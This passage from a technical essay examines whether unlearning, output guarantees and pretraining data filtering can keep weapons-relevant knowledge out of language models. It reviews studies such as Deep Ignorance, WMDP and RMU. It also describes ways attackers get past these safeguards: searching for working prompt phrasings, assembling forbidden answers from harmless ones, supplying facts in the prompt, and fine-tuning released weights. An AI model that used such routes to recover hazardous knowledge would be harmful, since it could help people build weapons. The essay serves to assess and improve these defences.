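| Pufferfish | Any listed fact | One of the listed accounts of the data | The change in the result between paired secrets |
| Attribute privacy | A summary of a sensitive column, or the population feature behind it | How the columns are related | The change that comes with a different summary |
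| Distribution privacy | Which distribution produced the data | The candidate distributions | The difference between their likely results |
| Inferential privacy | One person's data | A prior with limited correlations | One record's effect and what it implies through correlated records |

### Hazardous facts as secrets

Of these definitions, Pufferfish comes closest to describing a model that lacks a piece of knowledge. Suppose a hazardous process works only at setting A, and an attacker does not know whether the right setting is A or B. The developer makes these two possibilities a pair of secrets. If the trained model would have looked nearly the same whichever one were true, the attacker can learn almost nothing about the setting from the model, however many documents mention the setting. Prompting could not get around this, provided the guarantee covers the weights and the attacker's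 beliefs are among those the developer listed, because prompting only processes what is already in the weights.

The earlier rule asserts a fact when a noisy count of supporting records exceeds 10. If 20 documents name whichever setting is correct, then under differential privacy at ε = 2 the rule is about a billion times more likely to assert "A" when A is true than when B is true. Pufferfish at ε = 2 would allow a ratio of at most 7.4.

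A simple fix in this case is to prevent the rule from ever outputting a claim about the setting. This satisfies Pufferfish for this secret and leaves every unrelated fact intact, whereas a very small ε would remove most of a model's knowledge. But the fix works only because the rule keeps a separate count for each fact. A neural network stores facts across shared weights, so a developer cannot simply switch off the part that depends on the setting.

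The developer also has to say what the training data would have looked like if B had been true. This is manageable for an arbitrary detail, such as an access code or the location of a store, because the same documents would exist with only that detail changed. It is harder for a fact of chemistry, because if a reaction needed a different temperature, other reactions might behave differently too, and the textbooks that explain them would then be different. A model that has learned ordinary chemistry well therefore provides evidence about the hazardous setting, even if no remaining document mentions it. To hide the setting completely, the developer would have to obscure the chemistry that predicts it, just as the shop had to obscure its sales figures to hide its customers' incomes.

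So these definitions suit secrets that have little connection to the knowledge worth keeping. Developers can often deal with such secrets by deleting or replacing the passages that state them, if they can find them. A stronger guarantee would be most valuable for the overlapping, dual-use parts of a subject, but it would also remove more useful knowledge there than elsewhere.

Pufferfish's guarantee is also limited to the beliefs that the developer thought to include in the list of adversaries. A person with graduate training may know that setting A goes with some harmless property of a material, and could ask the model about that property instead. If the developer assumed that adversaries lack this knowledge, the guarantee does not apply to this user. Adding every expert's knowledge to the list would bring back the problem in the no-free-lunch theorem.

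Pufferfish guarantees also do not always compose. Two releases may each hide a secret but reveal it when combined, whereas under differential privacy the privacy losses add up predictably. This matters to a company that trains a new model on much the same data every few months, since an attacker could compare the versions. A procedure also consists of many facts and some practical skill, and a set of paired secrets describes skill poorly. The developer could protect every listed number in a procedure and still produce a model that helps a user work out why an attempt failed.

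None of this work has reached the scale of a general-purpose language model. Allouah and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, short messages and comments, and small images, while Pandey and Kulkarni analysed mathematically convenient families of distributions. The papers on Pufferfish, attribute privacy and distribution privacy mainly concern statistics from structured data, where the data's owner can list the columns and estimate how they are related. Nobody has a comparable description of how millions of web documents would change if one scientific fact were different.

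## Guarantees about what the model outputs

A developer could instead guarantee limits on what the model outputs, regardless of what data it was trained on. Alkhatib and colleagues argue for this in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They prefer a model that trained on your data but comes with a certificate that it won't reveal private information about you to one that never trained on your data but might still reveal such information.

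People who never agreed to the use of their data might reasonably object to a guarantee that covers only what a model outputs. Such a guarantee is easier to accept for weapons, because few people would mind that a model had trained on a document about nerve agents if it could not help anyone make them. A limit on outputs also has an advantage over differential privacy here, because it applies to the answer itself and is no weaker when 1,000 documents contain that answer than when one does.

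### What a retrained model still knows

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that retraining without the forget set is a poor standard, partly because networks with similar weights can behave very differently. They flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This changed the weights as a whole by at most 2%, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

That is a good argument against judging unlearning by the distance between two sets of weights. It does not apply to (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which limits the probability of every set of models, including the set of all models that answer a particular question correctly. In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) also show that a certified unlearning method and retraining can produce networks that rely on different parts of the same photograph. But they acknowledge that the certificate compares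 this method with some training procedure that never used the forget set, not necessarily the original one. A difference from ordinary retraining is therefore unsurprising.

The stronger evidence comes from conformal prediction, a method that makes a classifier output a set of labels instead of its single best guess. Suppose the set should contain the right label 95% of the time. The developer takes 999 labelled images that were not used in training and scores each as one minus the probability the model assigns to the right label. The 950th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its right label's score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 scores, so the set has a 95% chance of containing that label.

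On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, retraining without the forget set reduced accuracy on that set from 84.06% to 33.07%, but the prediction sets still nearly always contained the right label. Alkhatib and colleagues report that the right label was missing for 0.06% of images before retraining and 0.08% after. These figures are probably proportions mislabelled as percentages, because the method aims to miss about 5% and *Conformal Unlearning* reports the same measure as a proportion. If so, coverage fell only from 94% to 92%. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a similar pattern in unlearned classifiers. In every setting tested, the prediction set still contained the right label for more than 30% of the forgotten images that the model misclassified.

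How much knowledge this shows depends on the size of the sets. In one of the *Conformal Unlearning* experiments, on images from 100 classes, the sets contained about 20 labels on average. Twenty labels picked at random would include the right one 20% of the time, so the retrained model did clearly better than chance on the forgotten images. But it only narrowed the answer to about 20 candidates, and someone who asks a question usually needs to know which one is right.

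The choice of forget set also matters. In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib and colleagues found similarly high coverage after removing clusters of similar images. These clusters need not match the labels, so one cluster of peacock photographs could be removed while other photographs labelled "peacock" stayed. If the ImageNet test worked the same way, the retrained model could learn the forgotten labels from other examples, much as it could learn a fact from the 950 documents left after a developer deletes 50 of 1,000.

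Alkhatib and colleagues also asked CommonCanvas, the image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, for SpongeBob SquarePants. It produced a recognisable SpongeBob, with yellow skin, two front teeth and a tie, and it could draw Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man too. However, its makers had filtered the pictures by licence, not by subject. The researchers think it plausible that some of the licensed pictures contained features of these characters, and they print a training example for several of them. As with Mickey Mouse, then, the filtering had not removed every picture CommonCanvas could have learned from.

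Their example from text is weaker. They prompted a version of the language model Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. When asked to name a sport played on broomsticks, the model answered "Quaffle", which is a ball in the books, and credited the sport to Terry Pratchett. This failure of one unlearning method is little evidence about retraining, because nobody had retrained the model without the books.

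### A definition based on answers

Alkhatib and colleagues propose a definition that needs no retrained reference. A grading function g scores each output against the right answer, and an output is admissible if its grade reaches a threshold λ. The developer chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, with α no larger than β. An unlearned model then satisfies (α, β)-output-control unlearning if

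Pr[the output is admissible] ≥ 1 − α, for prompts from the retain distribution, and

Pr[the output is inadmissible] ≥ β, for prompts from the forget distribution.

For example, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must give good answers to at least 95% of ordinary questions and at most 1% of questions about the weapon.

The two conditions make sense together only if the grade measures whether an answer is correct or useful. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest grading how toxic or biased an output is, but a single such grade does not fit both conditions. If harmless outputs get high grades, the second condition requires harmful outputs on the forget prompts. Reversing the scale makes the first condition require harmful outputs on all other prompts.

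The definition doesn't specify a method, so a developer may change the weights, add a filter or do both. In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026), a verifier scores each response from a language model. If the score is too low, the model receives the verifier's reasoning and writes a new response. Like any filter, this method leaves the knowledge in the weights.

In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib and colleagues instead trained image classifiers to leave the forgotten labels out of their prediction sets. In one test on five clusters of images, their classifiers left out the correct label for 29% to 37% of the forgotten images, compared with 9% for a retrained network. This rate has a ceiling. If the sets may miss 5% of all labels and the forget data make up 10% of the total, the sets can miss at most half of the forgotten labels (0.05/0.10 = 0.5). The ceiling is not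 a problem for a rare subject, but the position paper concedes that this work offers no certified procedure for reaching a chosen β.

Yoon and colleagues would not call any of this unlearning. They accept that preventing unsafe answers meets a real need and often works at scale without access to the training data. But what a model should not say varies by application, and if controlling its answers and deleting data are both called unlearning, readers can't tell whether a method is meant to match a retrained model or only to follow a policy.

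Alkhatib and colleagues see having to choose a grade as an advantage, because the choice makes explicit which harm the guarantee covers. They also grant that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy a law that forbids using someone's data.

### What a sample of prompts can establish

To certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, a developer needs a calibration set of prompts that were not used in the unlearning. Alkhatib and colleagues recommend a framework called learn-then-test, in which the developer picks candidate settings, such as how strongly to unlearn. For each setting, the developer first assumes that the failure rate is above the limit, and accepts the setting only if the test results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

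Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives useful answers to at most 1% of hazardous questions, and counts each useful answer as a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 prompts without a failure support a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the model failed once, the developer would need 473 prompts for the same conclusion. If the developer tried 20 settings on the same prompts, one might pass by luck, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to 597 failure-free prompts.

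Alkhatib and colleagues suggest choosing λ to meet the targets for α and β. This is risky for knowledge about weapons, because λ determines which answers count as useful. A developer could meet the target on hazardous questions by raising λ, without changing any answers, as long as enough ordinary answers still counted as useful. The developer should therefore fix λ before the test, based on how much help an answer would give.

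Even a low failure rate can be too high for a model that people use often. At a rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Failure-free prompts needed to support it | Chance of a failure in 100 attempts | Chance of a failure in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
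| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% | 63% |

To limit the chance of any failure in 10,000 attempts to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million. To support that rate, the developer would need about 3 million test prompts without a failure. These figures also depend on the grader never overlooking a useful answer.

Real attempts may not be independent. A rate of 1% could mean that every prompt works 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts work every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing, but anyone who finds a working prompt can reuse it and share it.

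### Users who look for a failure

The statistics are also valid only if the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts people will use. A malicious user violates this condition by searching for prompts that work. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to phrase a hazardous question, and 100 of them get a useful answer. Testing a random sample will correctly put the failure rate at about 1%. But someone who tries one phrasing after another will probably find a working one within about 100 attempts, and someone who copies a working one from a forum needs only a single attempt.

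Alkhatib and colleagues accept that this limitation is "substantive" but consider it "methodologically manageable". They point to versions of conformal prediction that allow for differences between testing and use. In *Conformal Unlearning*, Alkhatib and colleagues describe one of these, in which the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to

1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ.

For each calibration example i, dᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much swapping that example with the new one changes the distribution of the scores. The weights wᵢ add up to slightly less than 1, and the developer can give more weight to the calibration examples most like those expected in use. If users' prompts differ slightly from the test prompts, so that every dᵢ is 0.02, a 95% guarantee falls to about 93%. If an attacker's prompts are unlike anything in the test, every dᵢ approaches 1 and the guarantee almost disappears.

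The correction handles gradual changes in use much better than attacks, because the developer has to know roughly how far the new prompts will differ from the old ones. That may be possible when ordinary users' interests change over time, but a malicious user can see how the model responds and adapt. *Conformal Unlearning* tested small shifts in the average and spread of image data, not inputs chosen to defeat the method.

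### Many harmless-looking answers

An attacker may be able to piece together a forbidden answer from permitted ones, much as ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one number out of 1,024 even though each answer reveals little. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) argues that dangerous knowledge may be exposed this way because facts depend on one another and often have harmless uses. It concludes that developers should measure how much a model's responses help an adversary infer dangerous information, instead of checking whether each response is dangerous.

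The idea is to limit how much a user learns about a harmful question over a whole series of answers. A simple version limits the probability that the user assigns to the right answer. Suppose each response can multiply this probability by at most e^ε, whatever the user has already learned. After k responses, it can have grown by a factor of at most e^(kε), the same growth as in group privacy. If a process works at only one of 1,000 equally likely settings, and ε is 0.1, the user's probability for the right setting could rise from 0.1% to about 1% after 23 responses. After 70 responses, the calculated maximum is above 100%, so it no longer limits what the user can learn.

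A limit of this kind could catch a series of questions that would each pass a test for dangerous content. But, as with Pufferfish, the developer has to make assumptions about what the user already knows. The developer also has to connect questions that one person spreads across several accounts, and cannot count what that person learns from another company's model. Once a user reaches the limit, the model has to refuse related questions or answer them vaguely, even if the user is a student revising for an exam. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that proper defences will "inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users".

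### Whether the model helps people do harm

Researchers measure what a model helps people do by comparing people who have access to it with people who do not, and they call the difference uplift. A limit on answers or on information doesn't measure this. In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had the internet without AI. On the trial's primary measure, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

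Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The result is therefore compatible with AI having doubled the success rate. The trial also can't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help people who already have laboratory experience.

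Even so, the trial measured uplift, which a removal certificate doesn't cover. A model might have memorized a virology textbook and provide no uplift, because participants can find the same facts online or because their experiments fail for lack of practical skill. A certificate would still require the developer to remove that knowledge. It would also miss the uplift from a model that has lost many facts about a pathogen but might still help someone work out why a step isn't working.

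Developers have to judge such help in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A developer typically sets a threshold in advance, such as the model being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. To judge whether a model has reached it, the developer may use written tests, experts who probe the model, and trials in which people plan with and without its help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

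This reasoning has no equivalent of the 95% confidence level, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. But it avoids one weakness of output control, which is that the public model might pass a test of its outputs only because it refuses, while retaining all its dangerous knowledge. Developers often run these capability tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

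A trial could also test unlearning directly by giving one group the original model and another the unlearned one. If the original model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% and unlearning removed all of that benefit, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had.

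## Whether excluding a subject from training leaves the model ignorant of it

A developer can train a model without the full concept set, meaning every record that teaches the subject, instead of controlling what the model outputs. This makes the model ignorant of the subject only if the developer finds nearly all of those records and the remaining data doesn't teach the same thing. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that specifying the full set may be impossible in practice. Several groups have filtered training data anyway and then tested their models' knowledge.

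### Filtering dual-use biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without dual-use biology, meaning biology that is useful for both medicine and weapons. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and instructions.

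The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two terms from a list of key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents decided which flagged documents to remove. The researchers used only the word list on the web text, which removed 8.42% of documents. On the final mixture, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

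O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, which are meant to be harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A model can beat chance on these questions without knowing any biology, because picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

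The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original WMDP questions. In the test that did not show the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on general tests, including 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

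O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded material by training them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. If filtering had only hidden the knowledge, one would expect some of it to return in the same way.

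This is good evidence that filtering can keep a model of this size from learning a specialised subject. But these models were not competitive with others of the same size, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once they passed 50% on WMDP. Keeping a model ignorant of a subject is easier if it would have learned only a little of it anyway.

### A filter with a smaller effect

Anthropic's researchers got a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the main experiment, they chose a small language model they had trained on labelled examples, used it to score every document, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data.

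Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over chance fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on ordinary science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly.

Two thirds of the advantage therefore remained after filtering. The filter may have missed many relevant documents, or the rest of the text may have taught some of the answers. Some of the advantage may not have been knowledge, given how well a test-taker can do by choosing the longest answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

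The classifier may have missed some harmful documents. It did well in a preliminary test, with an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But a language model had written the test documents by answering harmless and harmful exam questions, and real web pages look different. The classifier with the highest F1, 0.96, was a much larger model that followed written instructions. When Chen and colleagues used it to double-check what the smaller classifier flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the artificial test documents were a poor guide to real training data.

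Some developers say they filter the training data for their commercial models. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), states that the company filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues list similar statements from several companies and note that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders can't tell whether these filters work more like O'Brien and colleagues' filter or more like Chen and colleagues'.

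### What gets past the filter

A filter that keeps or deletes whole documents can miss part of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, which Radford helped make, was trained on English web pages but acquired a basic ability in French because some of those pages quoted a little of it. Deleting every page that contained French would also discard a lot of English.

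Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases in each document. In the stronger version of the method, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text.

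For the largest model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of about 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

The slowdown also grew with model size, but it is a relative measure. Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 100,000 times as much computation as the largest one in this experiment. If the slowdown were still 7,000-fold, the new model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 14 times the computation of the experiment's largest model. To keep the new model as ignorant as the experiment's largest filtered model, the slowdown would have to reach 700 million. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*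 (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same relative improvement in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but also reports that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

There is also evidence that bigger models need better filters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow. If models learn hazardous facts in the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents will eventually let through enough to teach those facts as training sets grow. This is compatible with the growing slowdown that Rathi and Radford found, because they measured average performance over many medical texts. A model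 could lag far behind on average and still learn a particular fact from the few documents that mention it.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues tried to make training less sensitive to missed documents. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on a document labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can change any parameter. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

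The method can work even when some documents are missed, because once the reserved parameters handle most of the subject, training on an unlabelled document about it also tends to change those parameters more than the others. Deleting them then removes much of what the model learned from the missed documents.

In the clearest test, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 Spanish tokens. The full dataset contained about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter would have had to catch roughly 99.87% of them to do as well. The leakage of Spanish also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

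Roland and colleagues developed a related method with a separate removable module for each subject, and tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. When they left out half of the document labels in one experiment, deleting a module removed more of the model's knowledge of its subject than filtering did, because the filter treated every unlabelled document as harmless.

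In both studies the missing labels were a random sample. The documents that a real filter misses are not, and the updates from training on them may not go to the reserved parameters. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than weapons chemistry is from ordinary chemistry. Anthropic's summary of their work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, states that the company has not applied the method to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

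### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues also measured how removing biology from English Wikipedia, where it made up 3.7% of the text, affects the performance of a 254-million-parameter model trained on it. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A stricter one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table compares each filtered model with one trained on everything. A penalty of 95% means that the unfiltered model could have matched the filtered model's performance with 5% of its own training computation.

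| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove biology and neighbouring articles | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the same total computation on fewer subjects, so they trained more on the rest. The stricter filter raised the penalty on biology by only one point, while raising the penalty on the neighbouring sciences from 7% to 67%.

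These penalties measure how well a model predicts text, and text about biology is mostly ordinary English. A model could therefore reach part of the baseline's performance without knowing any biology. The figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how much biology each model knew.

Other experiments show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine slightly reduced scores in biology. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities, but their tests of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics, where one would expect the largest loss, because these fields overlap too much with the hazardous questions. According to figures quoted by Shilov and colleagues, when a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was run at a setting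 that caught 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

A model ignorant of a subject can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it, though a crude filter can prevent this. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

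### Skills without a set of documents

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise facts, because models learn these from a small share of documents. Filtering seems less able to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language. In other groups' experiments, harmful behaviour was sometimes easier to elicit from models trained on less toxic text.

Many of the skills that would help someone build a weapon can be learned from text that a filter for hazardous material would leave in. A model learns to balance a chemical equation from school textbooks, and to find out why an experiment failed from laboratory manuals, engineering forums and discussions of faulty code. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but some text can improve a model's medical ability without containing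 any such knowledge.

Removing these skills would also defeat the purpose of training the model. An assistant can be useful without knowing a list of facts about pathogens, but not without being able to reason about cause and effect. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### Facts that no document states

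In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could work out a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. In one experiment, they gave a city a meaningless name, "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from known cities. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal much about its location, and added noise to the distances.

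The unknown city was Paris. After training, the model could often identify the city, its country and what people there ate, although no training document contained this information. Treutlein and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten separately trained models, each of which had to identify five cities from about 5,000 statements per city. The models consistently gave the right answer more often than they would have by chance.

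Four other tasks tested different kinds of inference:

- From the results of individual coin flips, the model had to work out how biased a coin was.
- From pairs of inputs and outputs, it had to identify a mathematical function, such as dividing by three and rounding down.
- In a harder version, two functions produced the outputs and nothing in the data named either of them.
- The last task gave the model only whether certain sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even, and asked for the hidden values.

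GPT-3.5 beat the baselines in all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in the four tasks given to both. But the results were unreliable, and the models failed to learn some functions at all.

The models seem to have made the inference during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, it did worse on every task. They didn't let the model reason step by step, so this comparison is weak evidence about what a model could infer from a prompt if it were allowed to.

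These experiments show that a model can learn a fact even after every statement of it has been deleted from the training data, but they are far from showing that a model would learn a hazardous fact from filtered web text. Each model trained on thousands of examples of one narrow task, while in ordinary training the relevant hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 also already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name to a familiar place. The coin and function tasks come closer to testing whether a model can discover something new, but they involve much simpler quantities than a chemical process does. Treutlein and colleagues call it an open question whether the ability extends to more complex facts.

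*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related ability of models to use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. It also cites experiments in which models described a behaviour they had been trained to display, although nobody had described it to them.

A model can also derive a fact by reasoning when it answers a question, though some facts are easier to derive than others. General chemistry offers clues to the right temperature for a reaction, but nobody can deduce which of several plausible mutations a particular laboratory observed, because that depended on what happened in the experiment. Filtering should therefore give more lasting protection for arbitrary details than for facts that follow from science the model keeps. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning might derive more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations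 old.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

Shumailov et al. argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that a model can still use knowledge that has been removed from it if a user supplies that knowledge in the prompt. A model that can understand and apply a scientific paper does not need to have seen it in training. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the model's ability to understand the material, which comes from general knowledge of science and language.

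O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking did not. But every combination of defences they tried failed when they first trained the model further on biology text and then gave it the abstract.

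The questions were designed so that anyone could find the answer in the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can still read, but not that it could use what it reads to help with a difficult task.

Search tools supply such papers automatically. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the added danger may be small, since a person with the search tool can find the same paper without the model. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing for a task that draws on fifty papers, where a model can read them all in minutes, compare their methods and explain how they apply to the user's problem. But a model that has never encountered a subject may not know what to search for. The experiment gave each model the right abstract, so it did not test whether the models could find it themselves.

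A company that runs its own model can restrict what the search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer could train one model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. The developer loses this control once people can download the model and attach any search tool. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He proposes aiming for a model that can neither learn the hazardous subject nor reason about it in context, which he considers an unsolved scientific problem.

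### Experiments that would settle the question

The most useful result would be a curve showing how accurately a model answers questions about a subject as the filter misses a larger share of the documents that teach that subject. Researchers could produce one by training the same model several times, leaving in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of those documents. Shilov and colleagues drew a similar curve for Spanish, but they measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could answer questions. With ordinary filtering, that ability to predict text recovered quickly once even a little Spanish got through.

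Such an experiment requires knowing every document that teaches the subject, which is impossible for real chemistry on the web. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a subject, such as a fictional family of materials with consistent properties, and writing all of the documents themselves. They could also control the indirect evidence by training one set of models with background documents from which a careful reader could derive the missing facts, and another set without them.

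The results would distinguish the two sources of failure. If models scored at chance when the filter missed nothing, but well above chance when it missed 0.1%, the main problem would be finding the documents. If they scored above chance with nothing missed, and only when the background documents were present, they would be deriving the facts from the background, and a better filter would not help unless it removed the background too.

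To test whether stronger reasoning closes the gap, researchers could take pairs of models that differ only in filtering and let both reason for longer and longer before answering. A filtered model that caught up would be deriving what it had missed. If the gap stayed the same, the deleted documents would contain something that reasoning can't replace. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether ignorance decreases as capabilities grow, which the relative measures used so far can hide. Removable modules could reduce the cost of training many large models. Roland and colleagues' method produces 16 combinations of four subjects from a single training run, though each combination only approximates a filtered model.

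The test would also need more questions than existing tests have. With 868 multiple-choice questions and scores near 25%, two models have to differ by about 4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, assuming their errors are independent. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take more than 14,000 questions.

A higher score would still not prove that a model had learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on deliberately false documents about biological threats, and scores on the hazardous questions often went up. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess. A convincing test would therefore require answers in the model's own words, about details that can't be guessed from the question.

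## Whether removed knowledge can be recovered from the weights

Editing a finished model's weights costs far less than retraining it on filtered data. While the developer hosts the model, the edit mainly has to withstand prompts. But people who download the weights can train the model further or change its internal calculations, and a guarantee about the released version's outputs doesn't cover the altered version. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive such changes, the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

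### The benchmark and its unlearning method

Most research on removing weapons knowledge starts from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones.

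Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to minimise

E‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α · E‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over ordinary text.

Here h_old and h_new are one layer's activations for token t before and after the edit, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a point that carries no useful information for the later layers. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

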